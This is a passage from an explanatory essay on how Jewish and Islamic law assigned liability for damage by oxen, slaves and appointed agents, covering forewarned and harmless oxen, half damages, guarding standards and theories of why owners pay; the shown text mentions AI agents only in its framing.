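# How Jewish and Islamic law assigned blame for harms done by animals, slaves and appointed agents, and what this suggests for AI agents

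## The two legal traditions and the question they shared

Jewish law, or halakhah, and Islamic law are religious legal systems that also cover ordinary private disputes, including disputes over who must pay for a loss. A good part of that law deals with whether people owe anything for harm they did not do themselves, such as when a farmer's ox, a householder's slave or a merchant's messenger causes damage. Jurists in both traditions worked on such cases for more than a thousand years. Legal scholars have recently returned to them because of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal with limited step-by-step human direction.

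In Exodus 21:35, one man's ox kills another man's ox. The two owners sell the live ox and split both the money and the carcass. But if the owner of the live ox already knew that it gored, he bears the whole loss.

The Pharisees and the Sadducees, two Jewish parties of the last centuries before the destruction of the Temple in 70 CE, debated whether an owner who pays for damage done by his ox should also pay for damage done by his slave. The Sadducees thought he certainly should, and the Pharisees thought he should not. One example in the debate is a slave whose master has made him angry and who burns a stranger's stack of grain. Posen Library's *Pharisees and Sadducees Debate Halakhah* has the exchange in English.

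In the last case, a man sends someone out with a flame and the fire does damage. If the carrier is a competent adult, the carrier pays. Jewish law ordinarily treats an appointed agent's act as the act of the person who sent him, so the rabbis had to explain this result. In the passage translated in Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Mem Bet, Part 5*, they explained it with the rule that there is no agency for wrongdoing.

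Animals, slaves and appointed agents all have wills of their own, but they differ in what they understand and whether they can pay for the harm they do. An ox has desires but doesn't know that an ox it injures belongs to somebody. A slave knows whose grain he is burning, but under rabbinic law he owns nothing to pay with. An agent understands what he is doing and can pay. The person who did wrong may therefore not be the person who can pay for the loss, and most of the rules are attempts to deal with this problem.

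### The texts and their dates

The Jewish material begins with Exodus 21 and 22, a series of short case laws that scholars commonly date to the first half of the first millennium BCE. They cover the goring ox, the uncovered pit, the grazing animal, the spreading fire and goods left in someone else's care. Around 200 CE Rabbi Judah the Patriarch, leader of the Jews of Roman Palestine, compiled the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic rulings arranged by subject. Its tractate on damages is Bava Kamma, "the first gate". *Mishnah Bava Kamma*, in the online library Sefaria, opens with four categories of damage: Ox, Pit, Fire and Maveh, an obscure term that later rabbis took to mean either an animal's eating or a human being. It then states that all four tend to do damage and that you are responsible for guarding them.

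Rabbinic discussion of the Mishnah then produced two Talmuds. Scholars in Galilee finished the Jerusalem Talmud around 400 CE. The Babylonian Talmud took shape over the following century and a half and became the more authoritative. Most of the disputes relevant here took place among the rabbis of these two works. Maimonides (1138–1204), a jurist, philosopher and physician in Egypt, later condensed the law into a code arranged by topic, the *Mishneh Torah*. He wrote its section on animals, pits and fires, *Damages to Property*, between about 1176 and 1178. He also gave reasons for the laws in his *Guide of the Perplexed*. Joseph Karo's *Shulchan Arukh*, first printed in 1565, became the standard code, and its section *Choshen Mishpat* contains the law of damages.

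Islamic law starts from the Qur'an, which Muslims believe God revealed to Muhammad between about 610 and 632. The Qur'an contains very little on damage to property, apart from a brief story in which David and Solomon judge a case about sheep that strayed into a field at night. Jurists found more in the hadith, reports of what Muhammad said, did or approved. Al-Bukhari and Muslim compiled the most respected Sunni collections in the ninth century. The four Sunni schools of law formed around the teachings of Abu Hanifa (died 767), Malik (died 795), al-Shafi'i (died 820) and Ibn Hanbal (died 855), and what is called "Islamic law" is very often a rule that one school accepted and another rejected.

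The Mejelle, the Ottoman civil code, was published in sixteen books between 1869 and 1876. The Ottomans were borrowing from French codes in most fields, but for contracts and civil wrongs they codified Hanafi law instead, according to the Iraq Legal Education Initiative's *The Law of Civil Responsibility* (2018). The drafting commission gave its reasons in a report printed at the front of Hooper's English translation, *Ottoman Civil Code*. The Hanafi school had split into so many opposing branches that judges struggled to find the accepted view, and too few judges had the training to search for it. The commission therefore chose one opinion on each question and began the code with ninety-nine general maxims, drawn largely from the sixteenth-century jurist Ibn Nujaym. This makes the Mejelle convenient to cite, but it is a state committee's selection from a single school, made with commerce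 in mind, and it has almost nothing on bodily injury.

### Compensation, punishment and debts before Heaven

Both traditions separate compensating a loss from punishing a wrongdoer. Article 1 of the Mejelle, the Ottoman civil code, divides worldly law into domestic relations, civil obligations and punishments, and compensation (*daman*) falls under civil obligations. A person can owe it without sin or intent. For example, a starving man may eat someone else's bread because necessity makes the forbidden act permissible (Article 21), but it does not cancel the owner's right, so he must later pay what the bread was worth (Article 33). A child who destroys another person's property also owes compensation from the child's own assets, and if there are none, the debt waits until the child can pay.

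The line between compensation and punishment is harder to see in Jewish law, because the rabbis put some penalties inside the civil law. When a previously harmless ox gores another animal, its owner pays half the loss. The notes to Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Bava Kamma 1.3* treat that half as a fine, since restitution would cover the whole loss. This classification mattered in practice because judges in Babylonia could order compensation but had no authority to impose fines.

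Exodus 21:28 requires that an ox that kills a person be stoned. *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 5* applies this whether or not the ox had a record of goring, and if it did, the owner also pays a ransom. In the chapter of the *Guide* available as CCEL's *Fifth Class, Compensation for Injury*, Maimonides argued that the death of the ox is a fine on its owner, who will guard his animal more closely if he stands to lose it. He was rejecting his critics' reading that the law punishes the animal, though it looks very much like it does. On his view, the court acts on the owner because he is the only party who can respond to a threat of loss.

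Jewish law also has a category between owing and not owing, for people who are exempt in human law but *liable before Heaven*, meaning that they ought to pay but no court will make them. Posen Library's *Mishnah Bava Kamma* places in this category a man who sends out a fire with a deaf-mute, a minor or someone of unsound mind. The carrier is not legally responsible because of incapacity, and the sender did not do the damage himself, so the victim has nobody to sue. Sefaria's *Bava Kamma 55b* lists four more cases from Rabbi Yehoshua: breaking down a fence so that someone's animal gets out, bending a neighbour's standing grain towards a fire, hiring false witnesses, and withholding testimony that would help somebody.

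In the case of the bent grain, the *Babylonian Talmud* uses the wind to decide whether a cause is too remote for a human court. The man who bent the stalks is liable in court if the fire could now reach them in a normal wind, but only before Heaven if it would take an unusual one.

Other entries on the list are unrelated to remoteness. The Posen Library's *Tosefta Bava Kamma*, from a companion collection to the Mishnah, includes an experienced physician who harms someone while giving a remedy on the court's order. This exemption presumably exists so that physicians will keep serving the court.

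Medieval commentators disagreed about what, if anything, a person liable before Heaven actually owes. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *An Offender who is Exempt at Law but Liable Before Heaven*, a lesson from an Israeli Talmud academy, sets out the positions. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, took the phrase to mean divine retribution, with no duty to pay the victim. Menachem ha-Meiri (1249–1315), who wrote in Provence, thought it meant a true debt, so that until the person pays, he is holding someone else's money, counts as a robber and cannot testify in court. The sixteenth-century Polish authority Solomon Luria, known as the Maharshal, limited the idea by holding that if the victim of indirect damage takes the sum himself, the court makes him give it back.

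The question is still debated. Rabbinical courts today often write into their arbitration agreements a power to award money for indirect damage, which the older law left to conscience. Critics ask whether a judgment on those terms is still a judgment of Torah law. The lesson's answer is that, if the Meiri was right, the courts are only enforcing what the wrongdoer already owed. Muslim jurists similarly distinguished what a judge can enforce (*qada'*) from what a person owes in conscience before God (*diyana*).

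### Fault, strict liability and foreseeability

Three modern terms help explain the rules, though the old jurists did not use them. A person is at *fault* if he took less care than the law expects. Under *strict liability*, he pays for the harm however careful he was. A harm is *foreseeable* if someone in his place could have expected it.

In the Mishnah, a sheep owner's liability for damage by his flock depends on fault. He owes nothing if he shut the flock in properly and the sheep still got out and ate a neighbour's crop, or if bandits broke the wall at night. He does owe if he left the sheep to suffer in the sun, or left them with someone unable to mind them. The rabbis defined a proper door as one that can withstand a typical wind. As in the case of the bent grain, a person has to plan only for an ordinary wind.

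When someone lit a fire on his own land and it spread, the rabbis tried to turn foreseeability into a distance. Rabbi Eleazar ben Azariah imagined the fire-lighter in the middle of a field large enough to sow a *kor* of grain, which gives about 137 cubits, or some 60 metres, in each direction. Rabbi Eliezer said 16 cubits, the width of a public road, and Rabbi Akiva said 50. Rabbi Simeon refused to name a distance because it all depends on the fire. The notes in *Mishnah Bava Qamma 6:4-5*, from the Center for Online Judaic Studies, explain the limits by what the fire-lighter had reason to suspect. On that explanation, Rabbi Simeon was applying the reason directly. A fixed distance is easier to apply but will sometimes be wrong.

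The rules are much stricter when people do damage with their own bodies. The rabbis classed a person as always forewarned, like an ox with a proven habit of causing harm. He pays in full for what he breaks, whether he meant to or not, awake or asleep. Article 92 of the Mejelle has much the same effect, requiring anyone who performs an act to make good the loss "even though not intentionally". Under Article 93, someone who only brings the act about is liable only if he acted intentionally.

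The Iraq Legal Education Initiative opens its account with a man who has a heart attack while driving carefully and crashes into a café. He owes nothing under a fault rule, so the café owner bears the cost, but the wording of Article 92 seems to make him pay. The argument for this result is that one of two blameless people must bear the loss, and his car did the damage. The argument against it is that no care on his part could have prevented the crash, so making him pay would not teach anyone to drive more safely.

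Maimonides came close to stating a general principle for harm done by one's property. In the *Guide*, he wrote that people answer for it "in so far as it is in our power to take care". This fits the sheepfold and the fire well, but not the sleeping man who rolls over and breaks a jar, unless he should have looked before he lay down. Broadly, both traditions hold people strictly liable for what they do themselves, but when an animal or another person comes in between, liability depends on care, knowledge and control. Jurists argued at length over the exceptions.

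### Unequal protection

The slaves in these texts were people held as property, and both legal systems allowed owners to buy, sell and inherit them. Some rules gave slaves protection. Under Exodus 21:26–27, for example, a master who destroyed a slave's eye or knocked out a tooth had to free the slave. But if an ox killed a "Canaanite" slave, the rabbinic term for any non-Jewish slave, the ox's owner paid the slave's master thirty *sela*, whether the slave would have sold for one dinar or a hundred *maneh* (ten thousand dinars). Maimonides explained the flat sum as half the value of a free person. Slaves also could not testify in damages cases.

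Islamic law also valued people differently by status. For the accidental killing of a free Muslim man, the killer's side owed a fixed sum of blood money. Most jurists halved it for a woman. For a Jew or Christian living under Muslim rule, the Hanafis required the full sum, the Malikis half and the Shafi'is a third. For a slave, it was generally the market price, paid to the owner.

Whether the Jewish rules protected property also depended on the owner's religion. The Mishnah limits liability to property belonging to "members of the covenant" (Jews). A later passage, in *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 3*, applies the limit to oxen. If a Jew's ox gores a gentile's ox, the Jew owes nothing. If a gentile's ox gores a Jew's, the gentile pays the full loss, even if the animal had never gored before.

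The rabbis of the Talmud saw the difficulty with a rule that made a gentile pay when his ox gored a Jew's ox but let a Jew go free when his ox gored a gentile's. The rule rests on the word "neighbour" in Exodus 21:35. If the word means only a fellow Jew, the gentile owner should also go free, and if it means anybody, the Jewish owner should pay. Rabbi Abbahu answered that the nations had failed to keep the seven basic commandments given to the descendants of Noah, and that God had therefore released their property to Israel. Ismar Schorsch, in the Jewish Theological Seminary's *Learning From a Gored Ox*, comments that this "rings hollow to everyone but the insider". The Talmud also tells of two Roman officials who studied the whole Torah, approved of everything but this rule, and promised not to report it. According to My Jewish Learning's *Bava Kamma 38*, it is doubtful that anyone ever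 put the rule into practice, since rabbis living under large empires could rarely have enforced it against a gentile.

Maimonides gave a different reason, which *Dealing with Changes in Reality after the Sealing of the Talmud* (Bazak, 2024) quotes at length. He wrote that gentiles do not hold owners responsible for their livestock, so a Jewish court judges a gentile's claim by the gentile's own law. Because gentiles do not guard their animals, they must also pay in full, as a penalty, for the harm those animals do. His account of gentile law fits the Islamic law of Egypt, where he lived and where an owner generally owed nothing for what his animal did of its own accord. It does not fit Roman law, which required the owner to pay or hand over the animal.

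The Meiri went further and limited the rule to certain peoples of the past, those without religion and law. Where a people keeps the seven commandments, he wrote, "their law by us is like our law by them". He thought this was even truer of nations bound by religion, among which he counted the Christians and Muslims of his own day.

Schorsch thinks views like the Meiri's prevailed in the end. Bazak is more cautious. The Shulchan Arukh includes the unequal ox rule without giving a reason for it, so nothing in the text suggests that the rule might lapse. When the Meiri took the same view on lost property, the Hungarian authority Moses Sofer (1762–1839) wrote that there was a religious duty to erase the passage, because the Meiri could not have written it. Abraham Isaac Kook, later chief rabbi of Mandatory Palestine, held that the law follows the Meiri.

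## The ox in Jewish law: habit, warning and the duty to guard

### What the four categories have in common

The rabbis treated Ox, Pit, Maveh and Fire as examples of a wider rule, which they found by asking why the Torah needed to mention each one. If it had mentioned only animals, someone could argue that fire creates no liability because it isn't alive. If it had mentioned only animals and fire, someone could excuse the man who dug a pit, because a pit, unlike an animal or a fire, doesn't move toward its victim. All four have in common only a tendency to do damage and someone's duty to guard them.

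Obadiah of Bartenura, a fifteenth-century Italian commentator, used those two features as a test for things the Torah never mentions. In his notes in *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 1 Mishnah 1*, a stone, knife or load left on a roof and blown down by an ordinary wind counts as a form of fire, because the wind carries it as it carries a flame. Under the next passage of the Mishnah, in Sefaria's translation, if I am bound to guard something and it does damage, the law treats me as having helped cause the damage. If I helped cause only part of it, I must pay for all of it.

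The rabbis disagreed about which kinds of animal damage the list covers. The Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma 2a-b* (2016) sets out three readings. Rav, a third-century Babylonian rabbi, took Ox to mean everything an ox does and Maveh to mean a human being. His contemporary Shmuel thought the list covered only damage that an owner should have expected from his property, so he took Ox to mean trampling and Maveh to mean eating. In the Jerusalem Talmud, Ox means goring, and Maveh means eating and trampling.

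Bartenura followed Shmuel and explained that the list omits goring because it covers only damage that the owner must pay for in full even the first time. A placid ox that gores once doesn't obviously "tend to do damage", so the rabbis needed separate rules for it.

### Goring, eating and trampling

The Talmud sorts the damage an ox does into horn, tooth and foot, and Maimonides lists what each covers in *The Laws of Damage to Property*. Horn covers goring, butting, biting, kicking and deliberately lying down on things. Tooth covers eating and other damage the animal does for its own benefit, such as rubbing itself against a wall and spoiling produce. Foot covers whatever it breaks while walking normally, including with its tail, its saddle, the bell round its neck or the cart it pulls.

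| Kind of damage | On the victim's land | In a public place | On the owner's own land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goring | Half the loss if harmless, all of it if forewarned | Half if harmless, all if forewarned | Nothing |
| Eating | All | Nothing | Nothing |
| Trampling | All | Nothing | Nothing |

The rule for eating and trampling comes from Exodus 22:4, which concerns an animal that grazes "in another's field". Maimonides added the practical reason that animals are allowed to walk in the street, and as they walk they eat what they pass and break what lies in their way. People who leave goods there therefore take the risk, but no one has to put up with goring in the street. An owner owes nothing for eating, trampling or goring on his own land, because he can answer that the harm would not have happened if the victim had stayed out.

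When two people share a courtyard, liability for damage by an animal depends on what they use the courtyard for. If they set it aside for produce and one of them brings in an animal, he pays for what it eats and tramples. If they use it for both produce and animals, he doesn't.

The classification of these cases depends on whether the behaviour is normal for the animal. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 15*, a translation of one page of the Babylonian Talmud, gives the example of a dog that eats lambs and a cat that eats a chicken. The rabbis classed this as goring rather than eating because they thought it strange for a dog or cat to attack large animals, so the owner paid half the damages the first time. If the prey was small, the attack was normal and the owner paid in full.

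The Talmud left a few cases undecided. Damage from an ox swishing its tail in the usual way counts as trampling, but damage from an ox swishing it wildly in the street was never settled. Maimonides ruled that the owner owes nothing in the undecided case, but that a victim who has already seized some of the owner's property may keep enough of it to cover half the loss.

When an ox gored on the victim's own land, Rabbi Tarfon required full payment even from the owner of a harmless ox, while the majority required half. The Mishnah's list of forewarned animals includes an ox that does damage on the victim's land, which fits only Rabbi Tarfon's view. An earlier clause in the same passage fits only the majority's. Shmuel told a pupil to stop trying to reconcile the two clauses and accept that they came from different rabbis. Bartenura rejects Rabbi Tarfon's rule in his notes in *Mishnayos Bava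 Kamma Perek 1 Mishnah 4*, and the table above follows the majority.

### How an ox becomes forewarned, and how it stops

An animal is *forewarned* (mu'ad) for an act that its kind does by nature, or that it has done often enough to make a habit. It is *harmless* (tam) for an act that is unusual for its kind and has not become its habit. The same ox is usually forewarned for some acts and harmless for others. From birth, it is forewarned for eating straw and harmless for goring. Maimonides ruled that it is forewarned for lying down on small jugs but harmless for lying down on large vessels.

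In *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 2 Mishnah 4*, two second-century rabbis, Judah bar Ilai and Meir, disagree about what proves that an ox has a habit of goring. Rabbi Judah requires witnesses to testify that it gored on three different days, while Rabbi Meir accepts three gorings, even within an hour. In the Talmud, Rabbi Meir argues that if three attacks spread over several days show a habit, three close together must show it even better. His opponents answer with an analogy from the laws of bodily impurity, in which three discharges on three days have an effect that three on one day do not.

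There is a good argument for Rabbi Judah's rule, though the analogy may not persuade a modern reader. An ox that gores three times in one afternoon may be only temporarily agitated, perhaps because something frightened it. The law follows Rabbi Judah, and Maimonides wrote that even a hundred attacks in one day don't make an animal forewarned.

The Talmud left open whether the three days are meant to establish the ox's character or to give its owner notice. If three pairs of witnesses come to court on a single day and testify about three earlier days, they have proved the habit, but the owner can say he is hearing of it for the first time. Maimonides treated that ox's status as unresolved.

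The two rabbis also disagreed about how an ox loses its forewarned status. Rabbi Judah required it to refrain from goring for three days, which Bartenura took to mean days on which it saw other oxen and left them alone. Rabbi Meir required that children be able to pull at it and play with it without being gored. On this point the law follows Rabbi Meir. An ox can therefore become forewarned in three days, but it must pass a much more demanding test to lose that status, and the test endangers children if the ox still gores.

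An ox is forewarned only for the kind of behaviour its record shows. *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 2* describes oxen that are forewarned for other oxen but not for other species, for people but not for animals, or for small animals but not for large ones. The owner pays in full if the victim is of a kind the ox is forewarned for, and half otherwise. Rabbi Judah accepted that an ox could be forewarned for Sabbaths but not for weekdays, and Maimonides considered an ox that was forewarned for its right horn only.

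The rabbis treated the wolf, lion, bear, leopard, snake and *bardelas* (which Bartenura thought was the hyena) as forewarned from the start, for any kind of attack, because everyone already knows they are dangerous. An ox becomes forewarned only after three incidents. Rabbi Eliezer made an exception for tame wild animals, though not for a tame snake. His view did not become law, so the owner of a tame lion that has never hurt anybody pays in full the first time it does.

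Forewarning requires someone who can receive the warning. *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 4* covers oxen owned by a deaf-mute, a minor or a person of unsound mind, whom the rabbis did not consider legally competent. If such an ox gores once, the owner owes nothing. If it is known to gore, the court appoints a steward and the witnesses testify before him, which makes the ox forewarned. Bartenura explains that payment for its next attack comes out of the owner's land.

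### Working out the payment

Suppose an ox worth 200 is killed and its carcass is worth 40. The victim keeps the carcass, so his loss is 160. If the attacking ox was classed as forewarned, its owner pays the full 160 from any of his property. If it was classed as harmless, he pays half, 80, and that sum can come only from the value of the attacking ox. If that ox is worth only 50, the victim gets 50, which leaves him with 90 including the carcass.

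When one ox kills another, the loss is the value of the dead ox when it was alive minus the value of its carcass. The owner of a forewarned ox owes the full loss. The owner of a harmless ox owes half the loss or the value of the attacking ox, whichever is smaller.

This differs from Exodus 21:35, where splitting the live ox and the carcass equally would give each owner half their combined value. Under the rabbis' rule, the victim keeps the carcass and receives half his loss, so he ends up with half the combined value of his own ox when alive and its carcass. The two results agree only when the oxen were originally worth the same. Rabbi Judah showed this with figures in *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 3 Mishnah 9*. Both oxen are worth 200 and the carcass 50, so each owner takes 100 from the live ox and 25 from the dead one.

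The verse needs another reading when the oxen differ in value. In one of Maimonides' examples, an ox worth 100 kills an ox worth 20 and leaves a carcass worth 4. Dividing everything equally would give the victim 52, more than twice what his ox was worth. The rabbis' rule gives him 8, half of the 16 he lost, and he keeps the carcass. The same verse also caps what the owner owes at the value of his ox, since the money there comes from selling the live ox. In another of Maimonides' examples, an ox worth 20 does damage for which half would be 50, and its owner can hand it over and owe nothing more.

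The carcass may change in value before the trial. *Hilchot Nizkei Mamon Chapter 7*, from the same section of his code, gives the example of an ox worth 200 whose carcass was worth 100 at death. If the carcass has fallen to 80 by the trial, the victim bears the drop, and the owner of the attacking ox still pays 100 if it was forewarned or 50 if it was harmless. If the carcass has risen to 120, the parties share the gain, so the payments fall to 90 and 45. The victim therefore has a reason to sell the carcass quickly.

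An ox classed as harmless that attacks several animals may not be worth enough to compensate every victim. In *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 1*, Rabbi Meir pays the last victim first and gives anything left to the one before. Rabbi Simeon treats each victim as a part-owner of the ox. Suppose the ox is worth 200 and kills two oxen in turn, each worth 200, whose carcasses are worthless. Rabbi Meir gives each victim 100 and the owner nothing. Under Rabbi Simeon's rule, the first victim already owns half of the ox when it attacks again, so he and the owner share the second loss. The second victim gets 100, and the first victim and the owner get 50 each.

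### When an ox kills or injures a person

If an ox injures a person without killing him, its owner pays for the damage at the usual half or full rate. The owner owes nothing for the victim's pain, medical costs, lost time or embarrassment, which a human attacker would have to pay for. Maimonides explained that the Torah imposes those payments only when one person injures another.

When an ox known to gore kills a person, both the ox and its owner may face death. Under Exodus 21:29, as given in Sefaria's *The Laws of Damages*, an owner who was warned and failed to guard the ox "shall be put to death" too, though the next verse lets him redeem his life by paying a ransom. The rabbis held that God would inflict the owner's death and no court could. *Mishnayos Eruchin Perek 3 Mishnah 3* sets the ransom at the price of the person killed, payable to the heirs.

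The rabbis usually treated the ransom as atonement, though it resembles compensation. If two partners own the ox, each pays a whole ransom, because each needs to atone. A steward who manages an ox for orphans pays for damage it does but pays no ransom if it kills someone. Sefaria's *Bava Kamma 40a* explains that minor orphans have nothing to atone for. Yet a court could seize the property of an owner who refused to pay, which is odd if the ransom is atonement.

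Commentators also had to explain how an ox could be forewarned for killing people if the court stoned it after the first death. The notes to *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 5* suggest that its three earlier victims were either gentiles, whose deaths did not lead to stoning, or people who were already dying, or that the ox had escaped to the marsh after each killing. Maimonides added that killing three animals would be enough to make an ox forewarned.

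An ox that kills a person is stoned only if it meant to kill. *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 6* describes an ox with a habit of rubbing against walls and knocking them onto people. If it rubs for its own pleasure and the wall kills someone, the ox is not stoned, but its owner pays the ransom because he knew about the habit.

The arena ox, which people trained to fight, is also not put to death for killing somebody. Exodus says "if an ox gores", and the rabbis took this to exclude an ox that others cause to gore. The English edition of the passage extends the exemption to the owner, but the Hebrew exempts only the ox and leaves open whether anybody pays. Maimonides similarly ruled that a dog is not stoned if someone sets it on a victim. But a snake is stoned even if a person presses its fangs against the victim's skin, because in his view the snake still releases the venom of its own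 accord.

### Are half damages compensation or a fine?

Two fourth-century Babylonian rabbis, Rav Pappa and Rav Huna son of Rav Yehoshua, disagreed about why the owner of a harmless ox pays half damages. Rav Pappa thought that ordinary oxen cannot be trusted not to gore, so owners must always guard against it. The owner should therefore pay in full, but the Torah lets him off half because he had no warning. Rav Huna thought that ordinary oxen can be trusted, so the owner should pay nothing, but the Torah fines him half the damage so that he will watch his ox more carefully.

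The Talmud tests the two positions against older texts. The best evidence for compensation is the Mishnah's statement that anyone who pays *more* than the damage does not pay on his own admission. This seems to imply that someone who pays less than the damage, as the owner of a harmless ox does, does pay on his own admission, which would make the payment compensation rather than a fine. The Talmud calls this a conclusive refutation of the fine view but still rules that half damages are a fine.

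The Talmud explains the contradiction with the case of pebbles. If an animal kicks up stones as it walks and they break something, the owner pays half the damage, and by tradition this half is compensation, not a fine. The Mishnah therefore could not state a single rule for everyone who pays less than the full damage. This shows that half payment in other cases could be a fine, but it does little to show that it is one, and the ruling seems to rest more on authority than on the proofs.

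The ruling matters when an owner confesses. Compensation is a debt from the moment of the loss, much like a loan, so an owner who admits the facts admits the debt. A fine becomes due only when a court imposes it on the evidence of witnesses. The rabbis based this on the Exodus verse that requires a double payment from the person "whom the judges condemn", which they read as excluding anyone who condemns himself.

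Suppose the harmless ox in the example killed its victim in an empty field. If the owner admits it, he owes none of the 80, and his neighbour bears the whole loss. If the ox had been forewarned, the owner would owe 160 on the same admission.

The ruling also meant that judges in Babylonia, who could not impose fines, could not order half damages. A victim there could keep any of the owner's property he had seized, or demand that the owner go with him to a court in the Land of Israel. The Babylonian court would excommunicate an owner who refused to go. It would also excommunicate an owner until he got rid of the danger, as it would for a vicious dog or a rickety ladder.

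According to AllDaf's *Half-Damage Is a Fine*, the fourth-century rabbi Rava held that an ox could not become forewarned in Babylonia, presumably because courts there could not try the first three gorings. Courts might therefore never order an owner to pay, even if his ox gored every week, and excommunication was the main pressure on him.

Later commentators interpret Rav Huna's view differently. Taragin's *Half Payment; Fine Collection (15b)* stresses that nobody expects an ordinary ox to gore, so it would be unfair to hold the owner responsible. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *50 payment tam animal* presents a reading from one of the Soloveitchik family of Talmudists, in which the law requires compensation only for damage by things that count as menaces. An ordinary ox is not a menace, so its owner does not owe compensation, however predictable the particular attack was. An owner who had private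 reasons to expect trouble ought therefore to pay compensation on the first reading, but on the second he would still owe only a fine until the ox had a record.

### How much guarding is enough?

*Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 9* gives three opinions on whether an owner must pay if he ties up his ox and locks the gate properly, but it gets out and gores. Rabbi Meir holds him liable whether the ox was harmless or forewarned. Rabbi Judah holds him liable if it was harmless but exempts him if it was forewarned. Rabbi Eliezer says the only way to guard a forewarned ox is to slaughter it.

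Bartenura explained that the dispute concerns ordinary guarding, meaning a door that can withstand an ordinary wind. Rabbi Meir held that this is not enough but accepted superior guarding, meaning a gate that would hold even in an unusual wind. Rabbi Eliezer held that even superior guarding is not enough for a forewarned ox, because the Torah forbids keeping something so dangerous at home. The law follows Rabbi Judah, but Bartenura added that slaughtering a forewarned ox is still a religious duty.

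Rabbi Judah's position is peculiar because an owner who locked up his ox properly is worse off if the ox had no record of goring. He based it on the wording of Exodus, which mentions an owner's failure to guard his ox only in the verses on an ox with such a record. He concluded that modest guarding satisfies those verses but does not help the owner of a previously harmless ox.

Bartenura softened this. He thought that a forewarned ox keeps its harmless side, so modest guarding cancels only the additional liability that came with the warnings, and the owner still pays half. Maimonides ruled that he pays nothing. The difference is easiest to see with the loss of 160, where the ox escaped through a door that would have held in an ordinary wind:

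| View | Harmless ox | Forewarned ox |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbi Meir | 80 | 160 |
| Rabbi Judah, as Bartenura read him | 80 | 80 |
| Rabbi Judah, as Maimonides read him | 80 | 0 |
| Rabbi Eliezer | Not stated | 160 |

Bartenura's version makes better sense as policy, because under it a bad record never helps the owner. Maimonides stayed closer to the Mishnah's wording, which simply exempts him. Still, Maimonides preserved the harmless side of the ox in at least one case. If the ox was forewarned for its right horn only and escaped after proper guarding, he ruled that the owner pays half whichever horn it used.

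The dispute concerns only goring. According to a tradition in Sefaria's text of the Talmud, the Torah requires less guarding in four cases: pit, fire, eating and trampling. Even Rabbi Meir can therefore agree that a shepherd whose sheep escape through a decent door owes nothing for the crops they eat.

### Why the owner pays

Everybody agrees that the owner of a forewarned ox pays the full loss only if the ox was his responsibility and he failed to guard it well enough. In *On the Obligation to Pay for Damage Caused by One's Property*, Michael Abraham, an Israeli rabbi and philosopher, describes a long argument among later commentators about which of these facts makes the owner liable. Some say he pays for his own negligence, and ownership matters only because it makes guarding the ox his job. Others say he pays because his property did the damage, and proper guarding excuses him, much as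 an unavoidable accident would.

The theories lead to different results when nobody knows what happened. Suppose a forewarned ox turns up loose beside the dead one, with no evidence about the state of the gate. If ownership creates the debt, the owner pays 160 unless he proves that he guarded the ox. If negligence creates it, the victim gets nothing unless he proves negligence. Abraham reports that two major authorities, the eighteenth-century *Penei Yehoshua* and the twentieth-century Hazon Ish, disagreed about who has the burden of proof.

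Several texts support the negligence theory. The Mishnah makes guarding the common feature of all four categories and ties a person's liability to what they were bound to guard. A keeper who takes charge of an ox pays for the damage it does even though he doesn't own it. Rav Huna also assumed the theory, since he thought an owner with no duty to guard against goring should, by rights, pay nothing.

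Other texts support ownership as the basis of liability. Maimonides opened his laws of damage by saying that owners must pay because their property did the damage. He also ruled that if a keeper guarded an animal excellently and it got out and did damage, the keeper is exempt and the owner pays (the website y2jcpa reproduces the passage with notes). If excellent guarding means that nobody was negligent, it's hard to see why the owner should pay, except that he owns the animal. One medieval commentary limits the ruling to goring, which removes some of the difficulty.

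The usual objection to the ownership theory is that it doesn't explain why owning something should be enough to make a person liable for the harm it does. Abraham notes that one modern Hasidic authority rejected the theory for this reason. His own answer is that property is a kind of extension of the person, so an owner is responsible for it roughly as he is for his hands. He also considers the idea that the ox itself owes the debt and its owner takes it over.

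He draws that idea from Nachmanides, the thirteenth-century Spanish commentator, who noted that a court stones even a wild ox with no owner. Nachmanides concluded that the stoning punishes the animal, whereas Maimonides had argued that it punishes the owner financially. Abraham would extend Nachmanides's view to compensation for damage. When an ownerless ox gores, the victim can take it, but if somebody else takes it first, the new owner owes nothing. The medieval commentators derived this exemption from a verse, and Abraham infers that without the verse the ox would have "owed" the victim.

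That last step is weak, because a verse that rules out an idea doesn't show that the idea would otherwise have been correct. Nachmanides' point about the wild ox is stronger, but it concerns killing, and he called the punishment a royal decree, meaning a command whose reason is hidden. Rabbi Chaim Soloveitchik explained the harmless ox without supposing that animals owe money. On his account, the owner is punished through a claim on the body of his ox.

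The negligence theory seems to fit the full payments best. It may also explain why the owner of a harmless ox pays half even if he locked the gate. The Talmud ruled that the half is a fine meant to make owners more careful, and the law can reasonably require more care to avoid a fine than to avoid paying compensation. Maimonides' ruling about the excellent keeper is harder to reconcile with the theory.

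In *Negligence and Strict Liability in the Babylonian and Palestinian Talmuds*, the legal historian Schick found that early Babylonian rabbis tended towards strict liability, while rabbis in Palestine looked for fault. Her online essay *Bava Kamma* describes a later change in Babylonia. In the third generation of Talmudic rabbis, Rabbah held a man liable for damage by a stone that fell from his lap when he stood up, even if he never knew it was there, though Rabbah also had a term for recklessness. By the fourth generation, Rava was basing liability on what people intended.

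In her clearest example, the Mishnah exempts a pedestrian from paying for a jug he trips over and breaks in the street. Early Babylonian rabbis found this so surprising that they supposed the street was dark, or full of jugs. Later rabbis accepted the plain meaning, and a Palestinian tradition explained that people don't usually watch the road as they walk.

Schick's evidence depends on the Talmud attributing sayings to the right rabbis, which some scholars doubt. She answers that the sayings fit the generations of the rabbis named and that later rabbis comment on them. Her cases mostly concern people who do damage with their own bodies, so they are weak evidence of why an owner pays for his ox. She considers the Mishnah's rules on animals already fault-based, since they depend on foreseeable risk and a duty to guard.

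The dispute over half damages does fit her chronology. Rav Pappa and Rav Huna belonged to the fifth generation, and both began with what an owner should expect of an ordinary ox.

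## Owners, keepers, borrowers and buyers: who answers when an animal changes hands

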